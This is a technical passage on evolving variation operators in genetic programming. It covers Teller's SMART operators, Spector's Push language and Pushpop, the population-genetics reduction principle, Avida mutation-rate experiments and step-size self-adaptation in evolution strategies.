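Before Edmonds evolved operators as programs, *Evolving Programmers* (Teller, 1996) had described recombination programs that evolve alongside a main population. Astro Teller, at Carnegie Mellon University, was using GP to classify signals such as images and sounds. He represented each program as a graph. Each node performs an action, and then one of its outgoing arcs leads to the next node. The choice of arc depends on the program's current state, so a program can contain loops. The program stops when it reaches a particular node, with its answer on top of a stack or in a set memory location.

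Recombining such programs is harder than recombining trees. A single link connects a subtree to the rest of its tree, so it can replace any other subtree. A piece of a graph may have many arcs leading in and out, and a crossover has to reconnect them. There was no obvious right way to do this, and Teller wanted the system to find a good one.

In *Algorithm Evolution with Internal Reinforcement for Signal Understanding* (Teller, 1998), these "SMART" operators could begin as random programs. The system tested them by letting them recombine members of the main population. Their fitness depended on the fitness of the programs they received and of the programs they produced. This measure is much like Edmonds' basic score, so it has the same difficulty with operators whose benefits are rare or delayed.

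The main population could also use a library of shared subroutines. At the end of each generation, the system replaced the worst library programs with subroutines from the most successful members of the population. It scored each library program by the fitness of the programs that called it and how often they did so. This method resembles the operator scoring and has a similar weakness, because a useless subroutine can get credit when good programs call it often.

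Teller reported positive results with SMART operators, but wrote that the 1996 chapter did not prove that the hurdles of evolving more complex representations had been cleared. The aim was for the operators to recombine graphs better than random recombination does. This is a lower bar than the one Edmonds set for MGP, which had to compete with subtree crossover, an operator that already worked well on trees. If evolved operators have an advantage, it should be easiest to find where people have not yet worked out a good operator.

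Edmonds acknowledged that MGP was less proven than Teller's techniques and harder to apply to networks. But he argued that MGP extended ordinary GP more directly and was therefore easier to compare with it. He was right, though the parity test made only a limited comparison.

It was also hard to tell how the SMART operators worked. Teller described a typical operator's process as "quite inscrutable", because control could move through the graph in complicated ways. The programs in the main population had the same representation, and he thought their opacity was a barrier to better operators, which would need to examine those programs in detail.

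Teller then changed direction. In the system at the center of his thesis, programs are networks through which data flows, and a procedure he designed estimates how much credit or blame to assign each node. Mutation and crossover use these estimates to choose where to make changes. This gives them information about the program they are changing, which the evolved operators would have had to compute themselves. It also means that a human again designs the operators. Teller evidently saw more promise in this approach, though the change does not show that SMART operators had failed.

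### Where the operators of the operators come from

Any such system also needs a way to vary its operators. Edmonds evolved only one level of operators and used ten fixed operators to vary them. In the short account of SMART operators in his thesis, Teller explained how they altered the main population but not what altered them.

A simpler solution would be to let the operators alter each other. Edmonds drew a diagram of this arrangement but left its effectiveness to further research. He doubted that the same operators would be best for altering both problem-solving programs and other operators, because the two kinds of program have different functions. He also considered a single population in which every member could act on any other. This would require great care in assigning fitness, for which he suggested something like the bucket brigade.

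In *Meta-Evolution in Graph GP*, Kantschik, Dittrich and colleagues (1999) evolved graphs, as Teller had, and tested self-application on speaker recognition (identifying people by their voices). They found that applying recombination operators directly to themselves did not work well, which fits Edmonds' doubt. They then added a meta level, a further set of recombination operators that recombined the pool of operators below. With this level in place, it became feasible even to let the top operators recombine themselves.

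It is not clear why a loop should work one level higher up, but the extra level may help by separating two jobs. In the direct loop, an operator has to be good at recombining both speaker-recognition programs and operators, and selection for one ability may damage the other. With a meta level, the operators that alter the base programs no longer have to alter themselves. The top operators still do two jobs, but both consist of recombining operators.

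The meta level's distance from the problem may also help. A bad change there reaches the base programs only through new operators, and selection can remove some of those operators first. However, the distance slows feedback.

Kantschik and colleagues reported that the system with a meta level performed better overall than other variants of graph GP. This result is encouraging, and in one respect more informative than the parity result, because they compared several ways of varying the recombination operators within the same family of systems. But it covers only one problem, and there was no established crossover for these programs to outperform.

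## How can a program build its own offspring?

Edmonds kept his operators separate from the programs they altered and wrote a small language for the operators. Spector had each program both solve the problem and produce its own offspring, so he needed a language that could do arithmetic, take code apart and reassemble it. The language also had to tolerate malformed code, because the first programs were random.

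Spector designed Push with these needs in mind. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) describes the language and two systems that use it. PushGP is an ordinary GP system with hand-written operators that evolves Push programs, while Pushpop is autoconstructive.

### One stack for each type of data

A stack is a pile of values. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the pile and leaves its result there. Push has a separate stack for each type of data, including integers, floating-point numbers (those with a decimal point), Boolean values and code. A Push program is an instruction, a constant, or a list of programs in parentheses. The interpreter puts each constant it reaches on the stack for that constant's type. It executes each instruction it reaches if the stacks hold enough inputs and otherwise skips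 it.

Spector, Perry and colleagues (2004), in *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description*, give an example that looks scrambled but runs without trouble:

`( 5 1.23 INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.* )`

The table below follows it item by item, with the top of each stack on the right.

| Next item | Effect | Integers | Floats |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | Adds a constant | 5 | |
| `1.23` | Adds a constant | 5 | 1.23 |
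| `INTEGER.+` | None, since it needs two integers | 5 | 1.23 |
| `( 4 )` | Adds the constant in the list | 5, 4 | 1.23 |
| `INTEGER.-` | Subtracts 4 from 5 | 1 | 1.23 |
| `5.67` | Adds a constant | 1 | 1.23, 5.67 |
| `FLOAT.*` | Multiplies the two floats | 1 | 6.9741 |

In a language with one stack for everything, the addition could have taken 1.23 as its second input and might then have crashed. In Push, an integer instruction takes only integers as input, wherever it appears in the program. This makes programs easy to rearrange. *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) shows two programs that both finish with 6, 9.3 and TRUE on their stacks. One has nine constants and instructions in a sensible order. The other has the same nine shuffled, plus two more instructions that the interpreter skips because their inputs are missing.

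In the exclusive-or example, only three of the 220 possible one-character changes left an expression that ran. In Push, any instruction can replace any other and the program will still run, though it may not do anything useful. Because of the skipping rule, a fair number of changes will have no effect, which matters for what can go wrong in Pushpop.

A program in a language with forgiving syntax can still loop forever or double its own code until it fills the memory, so the interpreter has to limit running time and program size. The PushGP runs in *The Push3 Execution Stack and the Evolution of Control* (Spector, Klein and Keijzer, 2005) limited programs to between 150 and 1,000 steps, depending on the run, and typically to between 100 and 250 items. An instruction that would have exceeded the size limit had no effect.

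### Code as one more type

Push has a separate stack for code, and programs can handle code much as they handle numbers. The instruction `CODE.QUOTE` puts the next item in the program on the code stack instead of executing it. Other instructions join two pieces of code, remove the first item from a list, extract a piece from the middle, insert one piece into another, or measure the length of a piece. There are also instructions that execute what is on the code stack, so a program can write a piece of code and then run it.

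The interpreter also normally puts a copy of the whole program on the code stack before the run starts. Spector and colleagues included this convention because it makes some recursive programs simpler to write, since a program can call itself by executing the copy. One PushGP run evolved a program that correctly computed factorials (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number) by repeatedly executing its own code.

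The convention is even more useful for a program that has to reproduce, because the program starts with access to its own code in a form it can alter.

### A program that leaves a child

Suppose the system treats whatever is on top of the code stack at the end of a run as the program's child. (Pushpop, which used the first version of Push, had a separate data type for children, presumably to keep them apart from code still in use. The example below uses the notation of the third version.) Let the problem be y = x³ + x² + x, and let the instruction `IN` put the input x on the integer stack. Here is a program, A, that makes a poor attempt at the problem but has a useful way of reproducing:

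`( CODE.QUOTE ( IN INTEGER.* IN INTEGER.+ ) CODE.CONS IN )`

Call the list inside it F. With an input of 3, A runs as follows.

| Step | Integer stack | Code stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | | A |
| `CODE.QUOTE` moves F to the code stack | | F, A |
| `CODE.CONS` puts A at the front of F | | `( A IN INTEGER.* IN INTEGER.+ )` |
| `IN` adds the input | 3 | `( A IN INTEGER.* IN INTEGER.+ )` |

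A's answer is 3, and its child, B, is A followed by four more instructions. When B runs, the copy of A inside it produces x, as before. The four extra instructions then multiply this by x and add x, so B computes x² + x. The copy of A also builds a child, but B is now on the code stack, so this child, C, is B followed by the same four instructions. C multiplies B's answer by x and adds x, which gives x³ + x² + x.

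| Program | Computes | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| B | x² + x | 2 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| C | x³ + x² + x | 3 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| D | x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 4 | 30 | 120 | 98 |

A random program is unlikely to be this well suited to the problem, but the example shows how a parent can pass on a way of varying to its child using only the program's own code. A's child-building code spreads only if A's descendants do well, and they do well for two generations. The same code then turns a perfect solution into D, which is worse than any of its ancestors. The operator's value depends on what it acts on, as with the graft that Edmonds' language could express.

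It is also easy to break. If A loses `CODE.CONS`, its answer stays the same, but F is now on top of the code stack at the end, so A's child is just F. F computes 2x, because its first multiplication is skipped for lack of a second integer. Its total error is 44, compared with A's 50, and in an ordinary tournament it would beat A's whole family up to that point. However, F has no instructions that handle code, so the only child it can leave is the exact copy of itself that the interpreter put on the stack. The damage to A therefore affects reproduction two generations later.

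### Why there is no separate operator language

Edmonds had to invent parts such as `subs` and `up1` for his operators, since the programs in his base population could only combine AND, OR and NOT. Push already includes equivalents. If a program can obtain a partner's code, it can perform half a crossover by inserting a random piece of that code at a random point in its own. It could also compare the two programs and recombine them only if, for example, the partner is shorter, or repeat a small mutation five times in a loop. Edmonds considered adding conditions to his operator language, whereas a Push program gets them from the same instructions it uses on the problem.

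Spector objects that meta-genetic programming separates programs from their methods of reproduction and generally restricts what those methods can be. He also argues that we have "very little clue" about the best way to generate offspring in ordinary GP, and none at all for richer kinds of program. He wanted programs to evolve together with their methods of reproduction, as organisms did in nature.

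Spector's objection to the restriction is the weaker one, since Edmonds could have given his operators a richer language. The operators' separation from the programs is harder to remove. In Edmonds' system, an operator that suits one kind of program has to act on whatever programs the system pairs it with, whereas in Spector's, an operator acts on the program that carries it.

A program uses the same stacks to solve its problem and to build its children, so a change that improves its answer may damage its children, or the other way round. For example, if A used an integer to choose where to cut its own code, any new arithmetic could move the cut. The space of possible operators is also much larger than Edmonds', which was already full of bad ones. Somebody still has to choose the instructions, too. Edmonds changed the outcome by removing three parts from his language, so Spector's choice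 of instructions probably also mattered, even though he never had to label any of them as operators.

### How Pushpop works

Spector introduced Pushpop in a 2001 conference paper. A generation goes like this:

1. The system starts with a population of programs, all of them random in the first generation.
2. It runs each program on the fitness cases. These runs give the program its score, and the program also builds its children during them.
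3. It holds tournaments based on the scores. The winners' children go into the next generation.
4. If there are too few children to fill the next generation, it adds new random programs.

To leave descendants, a program therefore needs code that produces children and enough fitness for those children to survive. Even the best program in the population contributes nothing to the next generation if its code produces no children.

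Pushpop also has instructions for reading the code of other programs in the population, which make recombination possible. Programs are not required to use them, or to use them at any set rate. Spector describes the individuals in such a system as controlling their own mutation rates, sexuality and reproductive timing. In ordinary GP, the user sets all of these before the run.

The main restriction is a ban on clones: a program can't have a child that is identical to itself. Without this rule, cloning would be the easiest way to reproduce. In the example above, a program would only have to leave the code stack alone. Edmonds had adjusted his operator language and scores to preserve variety, whereas Spector just ruled out the worst case. He did allow near-clones, though, so a program could satisfy the rule by changing a single instruction, even one that the interpreter always skips. (Later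 systems closed some of these gaps with stricter rules.)

The ban leaves the first generations with very few parents, because most random programs produce either no child or only an exact copy of themselves. The system fills the remaining places with new random programs. It stops adding them once the population is reproductively competent, meaning that its programs produce enough children that differ from their parents to fill each generation. From then on, all new variation comes from the programs themselves.

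Producing children during fitness testing saves computation because the same runs serve both purposes. It also means a child can depend on the test input, which is on the stacks while the program builds the child. This is odd for a method of reproduction, since a useful operator would presumably have to give good results whatever the input. By 2010, Spector had moved reproduction out of fitness testing.

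### Tierra and Avida

Programs that copy themselves existed before Pushpop. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, and Avida, which followed a few years later, both contain populations of small machine-code programs that reproduce by copying their own instructions. Researchers use them as a kind of artificial life to study evolution itself. Spector named both as relatives of Pushpop and listed three ways Pushpop differs from them.

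Tierra and Avida start with a hand-written ancestor that can already copy itself, whereas Pushpop starts with random programs, and reproduction has to appear among them. Tierra and Avida also rely on what Spector calls "cosmic ray" mutation, in which the system changes a program's instructions at random from outside. Spector said that both systems are weak at solving problems.

Mutation from outside the program matters most here. Even if a program in Tierra copies itself perfectly, its descendants will vary because the system itself introduces errors. A lineage there can evolve to copy faster or to withstand errors better, but it doesn't have to find a good way of varying, and it can't lose its supply of variation altogether. In a reproductively competent Pushpop population, a lineage varies only as far as its own code makes it vary. This tests much more directly whether evolution can find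 good operators, but it is also a riskier way to run a search.

The difference in starting point is not entirely clear-cut, because Pushpop's random newcomers are also an outside source of variation, and they keep coming until reproduction works. Spector also wrote a language in which self-copying is very easy, and he banned clones so that only reproduction with changes counts. This was a good deal of help, although none of it specified how the programs should vary.

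Other researchers had evolved self-reproducing programs without a hand-written ancestor, but Spector notes that these programs generally made exact copies and so did not improve. He cites Koza's work as an exception, in which programs improved but had very limited means of solving problems and building offspring.

### When the way of reproducing changes

Spector reports that reproduction did appear among Pushpop's random programs, which answers a basic worry about autoconstruction, that random code would never manage to reproduce. The supply of newcomers gave the system many attempts. Any newcomer that could reproduce with changes had a clear advantage over rivals that left no children, so selection for this ability must have been strong.

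Later evolution is harder to interpret. Since the programs determine how they reproduce, a population's rate of recombination can change during a run without anyone adjusting it. Suppose a researcher found that calls to instructions that read other programs' code became much rarer as the programs improved.

Calls to instructions that read another program's code may have become rarer because selection favored less recombination, since foreign code is more likely to damage a good program than a bad one. But there are simpler explanations. One lineage might have taken over because its programs scored better, and happened to contain few of these instructions. The early count would also include randomly generated programs, which call the instructions at a rate that depends on how common they are in random code, so part of the fall could have occurred as those programs disappeared. Fewer calls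 also don't necessarily mean fewer recombined children, because a program may read another's code and then discard it.

To tell these explanations apart, one could repeat the run many times and compare the results with runs in which the tournaments ignored fitness. If recombination fell just as far in those runs, better programs would not explain the fall.

### Diverse and still stuck

Reproducing with changes is not enough to solve a problem. A Pushpop population could in principle stay diverse and keep producing new children while its best program stopped improving well short of a solution.

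This would be stagnation without diversity collapse, and the ban on clones does not prevent it. Such a population still has differences for selection to act on, but it lacks a supply of differences that lead to better programs.

It is easy to construct a lineage that behaves like this. Take the program

`( CODE.QUOTE INTEGER.+ CODE.CONS IN )`

It works like A, except that it adds only one instruction, `INTEGER.+`, to each child. Its answer is x. Its child computes x and then reaches an addition with only one integer on the stack, so the interpreter skips the addition and the answer is x again. The same happens in every later descendant. Each descendant therefore differs from its parent but has the same fitness. If the size limit is 64, and each instruction and each pair of parentheses counts as one, the founder can have 29 generations of these descendants.

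Such a lineage can survive tournaments for a long time if its fitness equals the best in the population. Its children never score worse than their parents, whereas a lineage that makes riskier changes loses most of its children to selection before it produces a good one. Evolved programs are far messier than this example, but it shows why a ban on clones can't guarantee useful variation. The ban compares only the code of parent and child, not their behavior.

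When Edmonds' system stopped improving, its operators visibly turned into copiers. A Pushpop population could stop improving while it still appeared to reproduce normally, which would make it harder to tell whether a run was permanently stuck or just needed more time.

### Are adapting populations reliably diverse?

A program can satisfy the ban with one trivial change per child. If the ban alone explained Pushpop's diversity, we would therefore expect populations full of near-clones, and the diversity would tell us little about evolution. Spector (2002), in *Adaptive populations of endogenously diversifying Pushpop organisms are reliably diverse*, examined whether the populations are in fact full of near-clones. "Endogenously diversifying" means that the variation comes from the organisms themselves.

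He ran populations of 1,024 programs for 2,048 generations on integer symbolic regression, in which a program has to reproduce the outputs of an unknown formula on whole numbers. He limited programs to a size of 64 and again prohibited cloning. Each run required about 2.1 million program evaluations, about 70 times as many as Edmonds' best MGP run needed for four-input parity. The problems are different, so these counts don't show which system is faster, but the runs were certainly long enough for Pushpop's behavior to stabilize.

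Spector measured how far each population had adapted to the problem, how much children differed from their mothers on average, and how many species the population contained. The mother is the program that builds the child, even if it also uses code from another program. He estimated the genetic distance between programs, and a species here is roughly a group of programs with similar code. Only some runs included the instructions for recombining with other programs.

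The adaptive populations had more species than the non-adaptive ones, and the differences between mothers and children varied less among them. On Spector's plot of the two measures, the adaptive populations fall in a fairly narrow band well above the level of near-clones, while the non-adaptive ones are more scattered. Spector calls diversification in adaptive populations "reliable" in this sense.

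Programs in the adaptive populations changed their children considerably more than the ban required, which suggests that some larger amount of change was useful, or at least went together with something useful. The band also has an upper edge. A child that shares almost nothing with its mother is close to a random program and will rarely inherit her fitness, so very large changes should be rare in populations that have made progress. A person who tunes a mutation rate looks for a similar middle range, but these populations reached theirs without anyone tuning it.

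Spector concluded that selection can promote diversity, and suggested that this might explain how diversifying reproduction arose in nature. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish the direction of cause, because he sorted the populations by how well they had adapted and then compared their diversity. Selection for fitness may have favored lineages that varied their children by a moderate amount. Alternatively, some populations may have started varying their children this way by luck and adapted because of it. In that case diversity would have promoted adaptation, and selection may have contributed little to the diversity. Both explanations could be true. Testing whether selection promotes diversity would require an experiment that changes only the strength of selection and then measures the number of species.

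The number of species is also an imperfect measure of useful variety, because programs with very different code may do the same thing, particularly in a language where so many instructions have no effect. A count of the different sets of answers the programs gave would have helped.

A population can be adaptive in this sense and still fail to solve its problem. In his 2010 summary of Pushpop, Spector listed the diversity findings as successes, but also noted "weak problem-solving power" and results that were difficult to analyze. Spector (2017) repeated both complaints about the early systems and added that they were hard to compare with ordinary GP or generalize from.

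Pushpop programs are hard to analyze partly because of the system's design. Evolved Push programs contain a lot of clutter, which PushGP can remove by deleting code at random and keeping the shorter version if it performs as well. This cut one evolved program for reversing a list from 56 instructions to seven, after which Spector and colleagues could explain how it worked. The same procedure would ruin a Pushpop program, because it tests only performance and would remove instructions that contribute nothing to the answer but may be essential for building children. Checking a deletion properly would require comparing the program's children before and after, and probably its grandchildren as well.

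## Why does selection tend to remove variation?

Spector banned clones from Pushpop because exact copying is the easiest way for a program to reproduce. It is also the most successful way in the short run, which is a problem for any system whose operators evolve. Selection acts on child-building code only through the descendants that carry it, and a small calculation shows that this second-order selection usually favors less variation.

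### A copier against a program that varies

Suppose two programs score equally well, but one makes exact copies of itself while the other alters its children. Of the altered children, 30% are too damaged to become parents, and the other 70% are as fit as their parent. Both programs have the same number of children on average, but each generation the second lineage's size relative to the first falls to 70% of what it was. If each lineage starts with 300 of the 600 places in a population, the varying one makes up 14% of the working programs after five generations and 3% after ten. After 18 generations, the expected number of working programs in the varying lineage is below one.

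Suppose that one altered child is better than its parent, and that programs have children in proportion to their fitness. If the child is s times as fit as the copier and varies its own children in the same way, its lineage grows by a factor of 0.7s per generation relative to the copier's. To outgrow the copier, it must be more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fit. A program 30% fitter than the rest of the population would still dwindle, because 0.7 × 1.3 is only 0.91. A program 50% fitter would gain 5% per generation and take about 130 generations to match 600 copiers in number.

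An improved child that only copies itself can succeed with a much smaller improvement, since it just has to be fitter than the old copier. The most successful lineage finds an improvement and then stops varying, so selection can remove a variation operator even from the lineage that has just benefited from it.

These figures assume that the population is large enough for averages to be reliable, the two lineages don't cross, the fitness cases stay the same, and undamaged children inherit the operator intact. Milder damage only delays the outcome. If the damaged children are half as fit and their descendants never recover, the undamaged part of the lineage still shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per generation.

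The way parents are selected matters more. Under tournament selection, two equally fit lineages still reproduce at a ratio of 0.7 to 1, because ruined programs lose to members of both. But the 1.43 threshold no longer applies to a rare improvement. With tournaments of seven, the single best program has about seven children on average, however small its lead, and its operator leaves 4.9 of them undamaged. The varying lineage must still last until an improvement appears. In the example with 300 programs on each side, it produces about 1,320 children before it disappears. The chance that at least one is an improvement is 73% if one altered child in 1,000 is an improvement, and 12% if one in 10,000 is.

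### The reduction principle

Population geneticists have studied the same question in genes. A modifier gene changes how often other genes mutate, recombine or migrate, but has no effect on an organism's own survival or number of offspring. Like child-building code, it spreads only through the success of the genes that accompany it.

*The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission* (Altenberg, 2008) traces the first analysis to a 1956 model by Motoo Kimura, in which a chromosomal change that stops recombination spreads if it occurs in a chromosome of above-average fitness. In the 1970s, Marc Feldman and his coworkers analyzed modifiers of recombination, mutation and migration, and repeatedly found that selection favored lower rates. This result became known as the reduction principle in 1980, according to *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments*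 (2011). Researchers found counterexamples to the rival idea that modifiers evolve to raise the population's mean fitness.

The early proofs covered only special cases. Feldman and Uri Liberman extended them to selection of any strength, but still with only two variants of each selected gene. Altenberg's 2008 proof removed the remaining restrictions of this kind. It applies to a population near equilibrium and a modifier that scales all changes between genotypes by the same factor. Such a modifier can invade if it reduces the changes, but not if it increases them.

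The proof is easiest to follow when the modifier always stays with the genes it affects, as child-building code does in a program that carries its own operator. Let α be the probability that reproduction alters a genotype. Then the matrix

M(α) = (1 − α)I + αS

describes the children, where I leaves every genotype as it is and S gives the probabilities of what an altered genotype becomes. Let D be a diagonal matrix of the genotypes' fitnesses, each divided by the population's mean. A rare modifier grows per generation by the largest eigenvalue of M(α)D. For the residents this is exactly 1, because they are at equilibrium. A theorem by Samuel Karlin shows that the eigenvalue falls as α rises, unless all the genotypes are equally fit. A newcomer with a lower α therefore has a growth factor above 1.

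For example, suppose a good genotype has a fitness of 1 and a bad one has a fitness of 0.5. An alteration turns either one into the other, so alteration itself isn't biased toward harm. The residents alter 30% of their children.

| Newcomer's chance of altering a child | Growth per generation relative to the residents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |

At equilibrium, 60% of the residents have the good genotype, and they produce 75% of the next generation because they have twice as many children each. Alterations therefore make 22.5% of all children worse than their parents and only 7.5% better. Selection has already given most children good parents, so undirected change mostly alters genotypes that already work. Even an operator that repaired the bad genotype and never changed the good one would only tie with the copier in the long run, because no genotype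 is better than the good one.

Recombination can separate the modifier from the genes it affects, which weakens the link between low rates and high fitness. But Altenberg shows that a modifier for perfect copying still invades even when it and the selected genes pass to offspring independently.

*An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (2009) points out that the result is unusually general for population genetics, since it holds for any number of genes and any pattern of selection among them. But the population must be very large, mate at random and be near equilibrium in a constant environment, and the modifier must have no direct effect on fitness. Under these conditions, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the only rate that no other rate can displace is the lowest possible one, which is typically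 zero.

### When more variation can win

Altenberg's model assumes that the new modifier can't produce any selected genotype that isn't already in the population. This is reasonable at equilibrium, but the purpose of GP is to find programs that the population doesn't yet contain. The principle therefore describes a run well when it is on a plateau and the population has already tried most of what it can easily reach, but poorly when the run is still finding improvements.

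The theorem also covers only the amount of change an operator makes, because the modifier scales every change equally. Edmonds' and Spector's operators can also alter the kind of change. The theorem doesn't apply to an operator that makes fewer harmful changes and more useful ones, which is the kind these systems are meant to find. But a random change to an operator can reduce variation much more easily than it can improve it.

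Far from equilibrium, a gene that raises the mutation rate, called a mutator, can spread because its lineage is more likely to produce the next improvement, and the mutator spreads with that improvement. This works best without sex, because recombination would separate the mutator from the improvement. In an autoconstructive system, the variation operator and the improvement are in the same program, so a successful child normally inherits the operator that made it. Philip Gerrish and colleagues predicted in 2007 that asexual populations could even undergo a runaway rise in mutation rates that ends in extinction.

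A changing environment can have a similar effect, since it keeps moving the population away from its peak. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* argues that poorly adapted populations have more beneficial mutations available and so could gain from a higher mutation rate. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* summarizes Earl and Deem's model of protein evolution, in which proteins could undergo both small point mutations and large swaps of material. Selection favored the large swaps when the environment changed faster or more drastically.

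*Code Factoring and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Van Belle and Ackley, 2002) also provides some evidence from GP. In its experiments, programs evolved to fit a formula that kept changing in a partly unpredictable way. Populations whose programs could define and reuse functions became better at adapting over time, presumably because one change to a shared function can replace several separate changes. The improvement was in the representation rather than the mutation rate.

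*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of improvement in self-replicating programs. Higher mutation rates helped populations adapt to entirely new environments, while changes in what mutations did to the programs helped with environments their ancestors had already met. The second kind is closer to what people hope to gain by evolving operators, but it depends on future environments resembling past ones.

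*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues tested the idea by forcing populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene. The sequence mutates very easily, so it acts as a fast, reversible switch. The review takes this as proof that evolvability can evolve. That seems right, but the experimenters had made success depend on the ability to change, and the switch produces one particular change that the bacteria needed again and again.

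In an ordinary GP run, the fitness cases normally stay the same throughout, so the environment is constant, and only the early part of the run is far from equilibrium.

### Mutation rates in Avida

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured how far evolved mutation rates fall short of the best ones. They used populations of 3,600 self-copying programs in Avida, each 100 instructions long. They first held the mutation rate constant at 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each value. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let each program inherit its parent's rate, with frequent small changes.

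| Mutation rate | Mean final fitness (log₁₀, relative to the ancestor) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

A program in Avida runs twice as fast for each rewarded logic function it performs, so its fitness doubles each time. The first two rows differ in fitness by about 33 doublings. The populations that started at a rate of 10 fell past the optimum without settling there. Those that started at 0.001 increased their rate for a while but stayed more than two orders of magnitude below the optimum.

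To try to get a better result, Clune and colleagues changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions and the size of the changes in the mutation rate. They also made increases more likely than decreases, and in one version they let the mutation rate apply to itself, so that programs with low rates rarely changed their rates. The evolved rates were too low in every case.

They also tested the copier against the varying program directly, in 50 runs. The two kinds of program were identical except that one had the best long-term rate and the other a rate of zero. The copiers eliminated the varying programs in every run, in fewer than 40 generations. In the earlier runs with fixed rates, the best long-term rate had not produced the highest fitness until about generation 230, so the varying programs were gone long before they could benefit from it.

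### Valleys

The next experiment shows when this happens. Clune and colleagues replaced Avida's fitness function with a simpler one. Each program had ten positions, each holding an A or a B, and its fitness depended only on how many Bs it had. Every 300 generations the environment switched between favoring Bs and favoring As, so there was always something to adapt to. In some versions, each additional copy of the favored letter raised fitness. In others, programs with intermediate numbers of Bs had the lowest possible fitness, which created a valley between two peaks.

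Without a valley, or with a narrow one, the rates evolved to near the optimum, and the populations did slightly better than with the best fixed rate. With wider valleys, the evolved rates were orders of magnitude too low. Crossing a wider valley took several mutations at once, so the best rate rose as the valley widened, but the evolved rate fell. So a changing environment maintains variation only if the population can reach the improvements soon enough.

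To test whether waiting was the cause, they let lineages with the best mutation rate, 0.24, compete with lineages at lower rates for 300 generations across a valley of width three. In half of the runs, one program from the faster-mutating lineage started on the far side of the valley, so the lineage did not have to wait for a beneficial mutation. The results against a rate of 0.06, from 250 runs of each kind, were as follows.

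| Outcome | With the wait | Without the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate took over | 149 | 242 |
| Lower rate took over | 24 | 0 |
| Neither took over | 77 | 8 |

Although the better rate usually won, rates fell far in the long runs because each of their 50 seasons gave a lower rate another chance to take over. If a lower rate took over with a probability of 24/250 per season, the chance of at least one takeover in 50 seasons would be more than 99%. This exaggerates the risk, because the lineages here started in equal numbers, while a new mutant starts alone. Each takeover also makes the next one easier, because a population that mutates less waits longer for its next improvement.

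Clune and colleagues concluded that a high fixed mutation rate will often beat an evolving one on complex problems. Parity looks like such a problem, since a program can't do better than guessing until it uses all four inputs, and a lineage may have to make several changes before any of them improves its fitness. It is probably unsurprising, then, that Edmonds' operators evolved into ones that just copy programs when the task was parity.

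### Step sizes in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies have evolved their own step sizes since the 1970s, and often with good results. Meyer-Nieberg (2007), in *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, analyzes how such methods steer the mutation process. Each candidate solution is a list of numbers x with its own step size σ. The usual rule makes a child by changing the step size first and then taking a step of that size:

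σ′ = σ · exp(τN(0,1))

x′ = x + σ′N(0, I)

N(0,1) is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and N(0, I) is a list of such numbers. τ controls how fast step sizes change. When τ is 0.3, about two thirds of children have a step size between 0.74 and 1.35 times their parent's. Multiplication keeps σ positive and makes halving as likely as doubling.

This works because an evolution strategy typically makes many children and keeps only the best few. On a smooth slope, about half of all small steps lead to a better solution, and larger steps lead to larger gains. If ten children take steps of the same size from the same parent, the best improves by an average of 1.54 times the step size multiplied by the steepness of the slope. A child that takes a tiny step is nearly a copy of its parent, so it loses to these siblings. Copying is a disadvantage here,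 as it was on Clune and colleagues' smooth landscapes.

Near a local optimum, a solution better than everything close to it, by contrast, every small step does harm and the smallest do the least, so selection reduces σ. This helps the search home in on the optimum if it is the global one, the best anywhere. If a better optimum lies some distance away, the search may never reach it. *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence* (Rudolph, 1999) proved that the probability of reaching the global optimum is in general less than one, even when the function is continuous.

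Even with unlimited time, a search with random steps may never escape a local solution if its chance of escaping shrinks fast enough. If the chance stayed at 1% per generation, the search would eventually escape. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every generation, the chances add up to only 2%, so the search will probably stay where it is forever. Shrinking step sizes can easily have this effect. Along a single dimension, a jump of at least ten step sizes in the right direction has a probability of about 10⁻²³. *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* (Rudolph, 2001) studies this situation, in which a search close to a local solution has to produce a child in a better region elsewhere.

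Other ways of adjusting the step size have the same weakness. Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth rule raises σ when more than a fifth of mutations are improvements and lowers it when fewer are. If the search reaches the edge of the permitted region, many steps land outside, the success rate falls, and the rule shrinks σ. *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces* proves that this can shrink the step size too early in a simple strategy with one parent and one child.

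Problems can also come from the rule that mutates the step size, rather than from selection. Omeradzic and Beyer, in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, found that on a function with many local optima, the step size could settle at a steady value that kept the search from converging. They traced this to a bias in the multiplication rule above. The factor exp(τN(0,1)) is as likely to be above 1 as below it, but its average is exp(τ²/2), which is 1.046 when τ is 0.3. Without selection, the average step size would grow about ninefold in 50 generations. They proposed drawing the changes from a normal distribution instead. A designer who lets the mutation rate evolve still has to choose how that rate mutates, and a seemingly neutral choice can keep the search from converging.

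### Better variation as a by-product

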